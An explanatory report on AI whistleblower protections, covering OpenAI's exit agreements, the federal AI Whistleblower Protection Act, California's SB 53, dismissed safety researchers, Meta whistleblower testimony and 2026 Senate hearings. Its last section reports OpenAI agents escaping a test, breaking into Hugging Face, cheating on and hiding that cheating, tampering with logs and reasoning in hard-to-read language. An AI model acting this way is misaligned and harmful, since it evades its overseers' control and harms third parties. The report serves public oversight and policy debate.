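Such a non-disparagement agreement restricts much more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement, because it covers even criticism based on public facts, not just company secrets. The threat to equity made the agreement hard to refuse, because AI companies pay staff largely in shares. Sayidali and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned when he refused to sign.

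The secrecy clause probably helped the arrangement last. Former employees who had signed could not tell people thinking of joining OpenAI about the arrangement, or complain about it together. Kokotajlo was free to talk because he had not signed.

In May 2024 Vox published an account of the agreements. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he had not known about a clause allowing this and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents giving OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, but his signature makes it harder to attribute the clause to junior lawyers.

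This is among the best supported of Saunders's claims, because OpenAI admitted that the clause existed and withdrew it four months before he testified. The company did so because of bad publicity, and another company could still have written the same terms.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill's text lists his first co-sponsors as the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, also lists the Democrat Elissa Slotkin. The House has a matching bill.

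The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and applies to almost any business that pays them. It would protect them when they report any of the following:

- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
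- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art.

Employees only need to reasonably believe that what they report meets one of these descriptions, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to address the problem.

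The clause on theft closely fits Saunders's own case. If he had told a senator in 2023 that hundreds of employees could get around the controls protecting GPT-4, he would have been describing a security lapse in one of the most advanced models of the time. He would not have had to show that the lapse was illegal or that anyone had exploited it.

The engineer's position is less certain. Nobody knows what the skipped test would have found, so she may struggle to name a *specific* danger. Her case would be much stronger if an earlier version of the model had already come close to the company's own limit, because managers would then have had a particular reason to run the test.

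### What an employee could win

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The bill's most useful provision for employees may be its burden of proof, which it borrows from the law for airline workers. An employee would need to show only that her report was a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). This matters because employers usually give another reason. According to the same paper, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to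 a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, she would not have to prove that her objections were the only or main reason for her dismissal.

Under the bill, no contract could take these rights away, including one that requires an employee to settle disputes through private arbitration before going to court. An agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped Saunders from giving information to a Senate committee. But the bill doesn't protect public criticism, so the same agreement could still have stopped him from giving a newspaper interview.

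### How much the bill owes to the testimony

Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn all took part in the September 2024 hearing. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, as Saunders had asked, and specifically mentions the theft of models, which he had warned about. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, describes the problem as AI companies allegedly using restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements to deter people from speaking.

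The resemblance doesn't prove that the hearing produced the bill. The press had already exposed OpenAI's agreement, the "Right to Warn" letter had described the gap in the law three months before the witnesses did, and the wording about danger comes from the older law for federal employees. Coons had a longer-standing reason, his concern about "how much more tech companies know" than regulators and the public do (Chris Coons's office, 2025). The testimony probably helped persuade the three senators who heard it, but they would have met the same arguments elsewhere.

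The bill also omits an office with AI expertise or a number for employees to call, which both Saunders and Mitchell wanted. It lists officials who may receive a report, but the engineer would still have to work out who the "appropriate regulatory official" was for a missing biology test.

### Objections to the bill

Most published criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to be stronger. LawAI, a legal research group, found that the bill met nearly all of the group's criteria for a good AI whistleblower law and considered the protection for reports of danger the most important part of the bill.

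Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could argue that almost any response, such as a meeting or a short review, was appropriate. Gitau and colleagues would instead protect reports of the danger itself. They are right that the phrase encourages this defence, although the reasonable-belief standard should weaken it, since an employee could reasonably believe that a single meeting was not enough.

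They also criticise the bill for covering breaches of federal law but not state law, even though the states have passed most of the country's AI rules. The bill doesn't clearly cover people who test a model for an outside organisation that the developer does not pay. These testers may be the first to notice that a company has published only its good results, and the company can end their access to the model.

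The bill promises double back pay but doesn't mention shares, which is surprising given what Saunders said. A judge could decide that cancelling someone's equity is discrimination, which the bill forbids, or that shares in a private company are too hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence to the bill would resolve this.

They also complain that the bill helps employees only after they have spoken. A company could keep using an agreement it knew no court would enforce, because staff would not know it was unenforceable and would stay quiet. The SEC already has a rule against this in finance. It can penalise a company for an agreement that discourages people from reporting to the agency, even if the agreement never silenced anyone, and one such case ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would have let a regulator act against OpenAI's exit agreement as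 soon as it learned of the terms.

In December 2025, whistleblower groups supported the bill in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) but opposed any deal in which Congress passed it but overrode state AI laws. They argued that without those laws, employees would have fewer violations to report and less hope that anyone would act. Toner had made a similar point to senators when she said that the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If a law requires a test, an engineer needs to show only that the company skipped it, without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

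### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 shows no later action. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year.

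Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, compared the two chambers' versions of the defence bill in mid-October. The full House had passed its version by then, but the Senate's had reached only the Armed Services Committee. Neither the original whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. The proposal has support from both parties and no prominent opponent, so its slow progress may be due more to a crowded calendar than to its contents.

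### California's narrower protection

California acted first with SB 53, its law on frontier AI, which has been in force since January 2026. The law includes whistleblower protections among its duties for developers.

| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
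| Which dangers count | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk |
| Which breaches of law count | Any federal law broken in connection with AI | SB 53 itself |
| Who can receive a report | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers able to act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues able to act |
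| Contracts | Cannot remove an employee's rights | Developers may not make contracts that prevent protected reports |

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk that a model might help someone poison a family would not meet this definition, although it could well be substantial and specific enough for the federal bill. The limit on who is protected may matter even more. A programmer who happened to discover that a test had been skipped would have no claim under these clauses if assessing risk was not part of the job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* is more favorable,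 calling the law a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

"Illusion" seems too harsh, because SB 53 is better than the federal bill in some respects. It bans contracts that prevent protected reports, so a developer breaks the law by writing one. It requires developers to tell the relevant employees about their rights, much as Mitchell had suggested, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

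SB 53 would also help the engineer because it now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer had promised the biological weapons test in its framework, skipping the test could itself be illegal. She could then report a breach of the law without proving that the model was dangerous. Even if her job had nothing to do with risk, she might be able to rely on California's older protection for workers who report lawbreaking.

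### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they made public on 8 October. The letter describes three quite different situations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

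Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, he also said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

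The company had given Wang access to an executive's email account for recruiting, and she said its IT staff had failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also sent staff an internal memo (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

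The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, an article about a letter in which 20 House Democrats questioned Altman over the dismissals. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, but disappearing messages make that hard to check. Many people who work on security use such messages out of habit, though they could also look like an attempt to hide something.

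OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers wrote their letter to defend themselves, with their reputations at stake. The company had good reason to protect information about its models, especially after rating one of them critical for cyberattacks. But it has not explained which of its "clear" policies Korbak broke, and he says some of the relevant ones did not yet exist.

### Would any law have covered them?

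Existing law does not protect the alleged disclosures to outside safety groups. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures of this kind, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the employees.

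SB 53 wouldn't change this. All three researchers probably had jobs the law covers, since they studied or assessed the risks of OpenAI's models, but neither METR nor Redwood Research is a government authority. The federal bill has the same limit. Gitau and colleagues want to amend it to protect public disclosure when internal or official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. That amendment might not have helped the researchers either, because they were talking privately to outside experts and described OpenAI as a place where they could raise concerns internally.

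Balesni, Korbak and Wang would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for what they had said inside the company and used the rules on information as an excuse. Balesni had discussed the loss of readable reasoning with board members, and both SB 53 and the federal bill protect some internal reports. He would have to show that he had warned them of a danger serious enough to qualify, which is different from negotiating an agreement between companies. Korbak would have to point to a similar warning. Wang's email mistake was not a report, so she would need evidence that the company had actually dismissed her for raising a concern.

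The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter came closer to addressing the witnesses' situation by asking companies to let staff take concerns to a suitable independent organisation. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes this. To add it, lawmakers would have to decide which organisations qualify and what they may do with a company's secrets, because a general right to talk to outsiders would also protect an employee who was careless or had been deceived.

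OpenAI can resolve some of this without a new law. The three researchers asked it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to bring independent assessors into the company. METR and the other assessors it admitted in November can now talk to staff with OpenAI's approval and on its terms.

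## What did former Meta employees tell the Senate in 2025?

Three former Meta employees testified under oath to Senate Judiciary subcommittees in 2025. Senators had internal company documents that supported their testimony. The September 2024 witnesses had not supplied such documents. In April, Sarah Wynn-Williams accused Meta of secretly helping the Chinese government. In September, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage said the company had stopped its researchers from finding out how often children were harmed in virtual reality (VR). Meta rejected both accounts. The documents mostly concern social media and VR headsets, and much of what the three witnesses said about AI models was opinion or came from the press.

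### Facebook's talks with China

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and was its director of global public policy. On 9 April 2025 she was the only witness at a hearing of the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chaired. In her written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) said Facebook had built and tested censorship tools with the Chinese Communist Party and deleted a dissident's account at Beijing's demand. She also said executives had decided to give the party access to user data, "including that of Americans", and had lied to Congress.

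Hawley displayed several of the documents, with employees' names blacked out. He read from notes of a meeting at which a Chinese official asked Facebook to deal with the page of Guo Wengui, a dissident living in the United States, according to Lima-Strong's transcript in Tech Policy Press (2025). Facebook took the page down in April 2017 and made the ban permanent that September. Its general counsel told another Senate committee that there had been no Chinese pressure and that the company had reviewed a report about the account in the usual way. The notes contradict his denial of pressure, but they don't establish why Facebook closed the account, because Guo could also have broken its rules.

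According to another document, in return for permission to operate, "Facebook will agree to grant the Chinese government access to Chinese user data". The evidence about Americans' data is weaker. Wynn-Williams said Facebook had considered putting servers in China that could not separate American data from Chinese data. When Hawley asked whether the Chinese government could have reached the American data, she said "potentially, yes". In her written statement, she credited Congress with preventing access through a data cable between the two countries. She described a risk that executives had accepted, but did not show that China ever received Americans' data this way.

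Blumenthal raised a written answer from 2018, in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Facebook was "not in a position to know exactly how" China would apply its content laws to the company. Wynn-Williams called this inaccurate. She said that by then Facebook had been talking to Chinese officials for four years, and that the officials had tested the censorship tool and asked for changes. Zuckerberg could partly defend his answer by pointing to the word "exactly", but a senator reading it would not have guessed that the tool existed.

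*Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes Meta as calling Wynn-Williams's account "old news" and saying that "Meta does not operate its services in China today". Meta did not deny the documents' account of 2014 to 2017 in either reply. Wynn-Williams answered that Meta has an $18 billion business in China. Her claim and Meta's statement about its services could both be true, because Meta can sell advertising to Chinese companies without offering Facebook to people in China.

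### What she knew about Llama and DeepSeek

Wynn-Williams testified that Facebook began briefing Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies in 2015. She said there was a "straight line" from those briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Llama, Meta's family of AI models. She also said Llama had contributed significantly to DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had surprised American developers a few months earlier.

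She was at the company when the briefings took place, and she offered senators documents in which Facebook described its expertise as part of its "value proposition" to the Chinese government. But when Grassley asked what AI information the company had handed over, and Hawley asked whether it had briefed officials on AI more than once, she told each of them that this was a great area to investigate. One of her examples was the Open Compute Project, whose members include Chinese companies. Facebook started that project to publish data centre designs for anyone to use, so those companies' membership isn't evidence of a secret transfer.

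She had no inside knowledge of Llama, because Meta released the first version more than five years after she left. At the hearing she relied on what had been "widely reported". Chinese researchers didn't need a briefing from 2015 to use Llama, since Meta lets people download its weights. That makes the claimed link between the briefing and their use of Llama hard to believe, although critics can still object to Meta's decision to release the weights.

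Wynn-Williams went further in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), writing that DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were both "built on Meta's Llama AI model". Her source was an Amazon web page about running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". DeepSeek had improved these versions of Llama by retraining them on answers from its own R1 model, a technique called distillation. The page is no evidence that DeepSeek built R1 on Llama, and its title doesn't mention Qwen.

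### The order against speaking

Wynn-Williams testified despite an order that, as she understood it, barred her from speaking to members of Congress. When she left Facebook, she accepted a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Meta began a private arbitration against her on 7 March 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March, and by the end of the next day an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, had sided with Meta, Fortune (2025) reported.

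The interim order forbade her to promote the book or make disparaging comments about Meta, even if she believed them to be true. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the order also required her to retract earlier comments and to stop the book's distribution as far as she could. It did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book. Gowen found that Meta had shown "a likelihood of success on the merits" of its contract claim, according to KQED. That finding did not address whether the book was accurate. She told senators she had missed the proceedings because Meta sent the notice to an email address from 2007.

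The order let her file claims with government agencies that enforce the law. Her side argued that this exception did not cover lawmakers, because Congress makes laws and doesn't enforce them. At the hearing she read a passage that she first attributed to Meta and then, when Blumenthal checked, to the arbitrator. According to the passage, permission to speak to legislators would create an exception that would "eat the rule", because nothing would stop them or their aides from "parroting" her criticism in public. This reasoning makes sense if the only aim is to enforce the contract, but it also means that a company could use a severance payment to keep a willing witness from Congress.

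She said she faced damages of $50,000 for each statement. The arbitration is private, so the public can't know whether Meta has claimed money for the testimony itself. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have covered little of what she said, because most of her testimony was not about AI.

In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta, asking a federal court in California to halt the arbitration and cancel the interim order, according to her lawyers at Selendy Gay in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). Pan Macmillan, which has an interest in the book, says in *Careless People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* that the order has also kept her from any engagement with the UK Parliament. Meta told Fortune (2026) that she was using the legal process to sell books and that her case was "divorced from reality".

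Lawyers argued the case before a judge in August. Meta said she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. That is Meta's best argument, since she was a lawyer and the payment was large. But the public and Congress also lose information, and they were not parties to the agreement.

In early December 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described Wynn-Williams as still under the order. A week earlier, she had said in a London lecture that she could not discuss her own case. She argued instead for freeing AI insiders from such contracts, because "the people who know are on the inside" (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective*, 2026).

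### Research on children in virtual reality

Sattizahn and Savage testified on 9 September 2025 before the subcommittee that had heard from Toner and Saunders a year earlier, now chaired by Blackburn. *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that both had researched VR safety at Meta. Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked there from 2018 to 2024 and spent the later years studying harm to people using the company's VR headsets. Savage worked there from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's safety in VR. She said that Meta had owned the technology for eight years before it hired her as the first person to study whether its VR software was safe for children.

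The former employees traced the problem to 2021, when another former employee, Frances Haugen, gave Congress internal research on how Meta's products affected teenagers. Sattizahn said that Meta's lawyers then took control of sensitive studies at every stage, limiting the questions researchers could ask, watching the data collection and altering the finished reports. He said the lawyers also told researchers to have outside contractors gather the data, so that Meta could have it erased if it was "too sensitive". His legal contacts told him dozens of times, he said, that some data was too risky to have because an outside audit would reveal that Meta had known about the harm.

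Savage described Project Horton, a study of users' true ages with a budget of more than $1 million and the approval of Meta's chief technology officer. Meta cancelled it without explanation. She believed that only Zuckerberg could have overruled the chief technology officer, and that accurate ages would have forced Meta to close a great many accounts. She knew directly of the cancellation, but inferred who had ordered it and why.

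Senator Padilla cited Sattizahn's January 2023 survey, in which nearly half of VR users reported harm and one in ten reported severe harm, such as racism or sexual inappropriateness. Sattizahn put the use of parental controls at between 2 and 10 per cent.

Other numbers were much rougher. Savage said that whenever she used VR, most of the people she met sounded younger than 13. Hawley concluded from this that most of Meta's VR users are under 13, and she agreed. But she may have met a disproportionate number of children, since children may gather in the social areas she visited while many adults play games or watch films alone. She had no better figure because, she said, Meta would not let her measure how many children came to harm.

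### What Meta deleted, and what it never asked

The most serious allegation concerned an interview in Germany, where Meta was about to resume selling headsets in 2022. Sattizahn said a boy told the researchers that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine. He said Meta tried to cut off the questions, but the boys' mother wanted her son to continue. Afterwards, he said, Meta told the researchers to delete their notes and recordings.

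Privacy law can be a good reason to delete a record about a young child, particularly when no parent has agreed to its collection. Sattizahn's statement that the mother gave explicit consent therefore matters, but he did not say whether she had agreed to let Meta keep a recording of what her son said about his brother.

When Senator Schiff asked for specifics, Sattizahn said lawyers had made him remove slides and lines from reports. Researchers also had to delete all their raw data within 90 days, so a finding that lawyers cut from a report would soon be gone altogether. If the earlier drafts survive, Meta could produce them to show what its lawyers removed.

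Blumenthal read out messages that *The Washington Post* had published the day before. In one, a Meta lawyer advised a researcher to phrase a question so that people "do not volunteer information about users under 13". On another occasion, the lawyer said the team could not destroy answers it had already collected, but could collect fewer in future. The advice about wording is still damaging, because it was a way to avoid collecting information about young children in the first place.

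Meta said the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that it stood by its researchers' work. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed to more than 180 studies on subjects including harm to young people. The number of studies is not evidence against the allegation that lawyers had shaped what such studies could find. In his later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn called Meta's responses to the newspaper "dishonest, at best".

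Sattizahn may have a grievance against Meta. According to Grassley, the company fired him six months after he told his managers that it was breaking a children's privacy law, although he had received a good performance review earlier that year. Savage now works for another company. But Sattizahn said that five other current and former Meta researchers had contributed to the disclosure, so the allegations don't depend on one dismissed employee.

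### Chatbots, and the comparison with September 2024

AI models came up mainly because of a leaked Meta guideline under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" with a chatbot. Both witnesses said the guideline did not surprise them. But Sattizahn said he had never worked on the chatbot team, and Klobuchar noted that both had left before Meta's push into generative AI, so the guideline itself is much better evidence about the chatbots than their reactions to it.

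Sattizahn knew more about ranking algorithms, the systems that choose what each Facebook user sees. He said that when he tried to make them safer by examining the variables behind their predictions, engineers told him they did not look at those variables. If a prediction worked and people spent more time on the site, they assumed it was good. Harris had told senators that safety staff struggle to show results. Sattizahn said managers at Meta told him to tie his safety work to user engagement, which is the wrong measure of that work.

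In both years, former employees testified under oath that commercial interests had weakened safety work, and the companies disagreed but sent no one to testify. Saunders said OpenAI's testers had too little time, whereas Sattizahn and Savage said Meta did not want to know what safety research would find. An AI developer could avoid such findings too, since a test result showing that a model is dangerous may also help someone sue the company. Neither Sattizahn nor Savage offered evidence that any developer had done this with an AI model.

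Schiff asked whether other technology companies behaved the same way. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony and knew people who had worked at Google, said that obeying lawyers so blindly was "pure Meta". He added that fast schedules led to compromises at every technology company. His testimony lends some support to what Saunders and Toner said about rushed launches, but it is also a reason not to assume that OpenAI or Google suppresses research because Meta may have done so.

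### Investigations, bills and court cases

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) was already looking into Wynn-Williams's claims before she testified, and wrote to Zuckerberg on 1 April about reports of what her book contained. The day after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) published a letter asking Zuckerberg to testify at a second one.

In July 2026, 15 months after the hearing, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again. He said his subcommittee was investigating whether Meta had misled Congress and whether anyone had obstructed its inquiry, and he asked for the company's arbitration filings by 14 August. He also asked Meta which of Wynn-Williams's factual claims it disputed.

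The September hearing led within eight days to a letter requesting all of Meta's internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025).

Senators were already working on the main bills they promoted at the two hearings. Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill five weeks after Wynn-Williams appeared, but he told her at the hearing that he was already working on it. Blackburn and Blumenthal used both sessions to argue for their Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take steps to prevent harm to children. The Senate had passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but it failed in the House. In May 2026, Grassley was still urging Congress to "take meaningful action to protect kids online" (*Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, 2026).

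Courts have put more pressure on Meta than the hearings did. In August 2026, a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between the company and 29 states over harm to young people, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Dozens of state attorneys general had taken action against Meta before Sattizahn and Savage testified.

Litigation may also test one of the two researchers' claims. They agreed with Senator Moody that Meta brought lawyers into sensitive research so that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, would shield the findings. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that in September 2026 a judge ordered Meta to re-examine its privilege claims on 300 documents. Lawyers suing the company had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with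 "a/c priv", the abbreviation for documents withheld as privileged. The order doesn't establish that Meta abused the privilege, but any documents Meta has to release could show whether its lawyers were giving legal advice or hiding research.

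## What did former AI researchers tell legislators in 2026?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Five days later he gave much the same warning to the New York City Council, which also heard from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Their most useful evidence was about working life inside the companies. Coxon said people no longer checked AI-written code very carefully, and Turner described a failed attempt to change a military contract. Their forecasts were more pessimistic than those senators heard in 2024 and have much less support.

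### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, about 700 of which took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

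Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September. In a letter to Altman, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unapproved message boards, and that its leaders restarted the tests in early July "without understanding what the agents were doing". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

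That answer addresses a specific charge only in general terms. If Hawley's dates are right, people at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks and its leaders went ahead anyway. Saunders had complained about something similar two years earlier.

### Who testified in the Senate

Hawley chaired the September hearing as head of a Homeland Security subcommittee that deals mainly with disaster management. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the official hearing page, gives the full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) names the five sworn witnesses:

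- Chris Painter, president of METR, which had investigated the break-in;
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies models that deceive people;
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University;
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial security firm;
- Kokotajlo, who now runs a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

Kokotajlo was the only former insider on the panel, and apparently the only former employee of a frontier developer to testify publicly about AI to Congress that year. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June, but the witness list in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* includes a serving Google executive and the head of an industry body, and nobody introduced as a former insider. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on AI dangers for 16 September.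 *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and could count as an insider, but a private briefing produces no public testimony.

Altman did not attend the September hearing. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, five days before the hearing, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, though OpenAI could have offered someone else. The private meetings are a poor substitute for testimony, because OpenAI's representatives can describe the company's testing there without taking an oath or leaving a transcript. Altman had told senators under oath in 2023 that OpenAI tested its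 models carefully, but they could not ask him at the hearing to reconcile the break-in with that account.

### Who pays, and what about China?

Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents do. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

Ohm told senators that existing law on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might cover some of these cases. Criminal hacking laws are a worse fit, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, and lawmakers wrote that requirement with human hackers in mind. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that the company would have to pay even if it had taken care. Hawley's standard would be harder for a victim to meet, because the victim would have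 to show that the developer had ignored a serious risk, and the evidence for that is usually in the company's files or its staff's memory.

Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about losing to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also raised this worry, saying policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not do the same.

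Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted the premise. He asked why the Chinese government, which had severely restricted the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy. Those restrictions are a good reason to think Beijing would not tolerate agents it can't control, but it could still race to build very capable agents that it believes it can control.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments were not enough. The day before, AI executives had signed another set at the White House, and President Trump had called those commitments "morally binding".

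### What Kokotajlo knew, and what he expected

Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. He told senators that he resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, almost the same reason Saunders gave, and partly so that he could speak more freely. He published his opening statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

He left OpenAI in 2024, two years before the break-in, so he knew about it from reports, as senators did. He was open about this in the Senate, where he said the agents had "apparently" gone through some alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. In New York he made the claim about the scores without "apparently". He also said that about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face. By Painter's figures, roughly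 1,200 agents joined a shared message board, but only some of them took part in the attack.

His main claim was that AI companies are bad at noticing misaligned behaviour and will get worse at it. He gave three reasons. Models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will act elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which Balesni had wanted companies to keep readable, is becoming harder to follow. And models that are very good at hacking may be able to hide the evidence of what they did.

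Other witnesses supported the second and third reasons. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said, explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Painter described agents trying to interfere with the logs of their work.

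Kokotajlo went too far when he said that behaviour in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations. Developers can still learn from the tests a model fails, even if it may be pretending when it passes. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the same week because of such failures.

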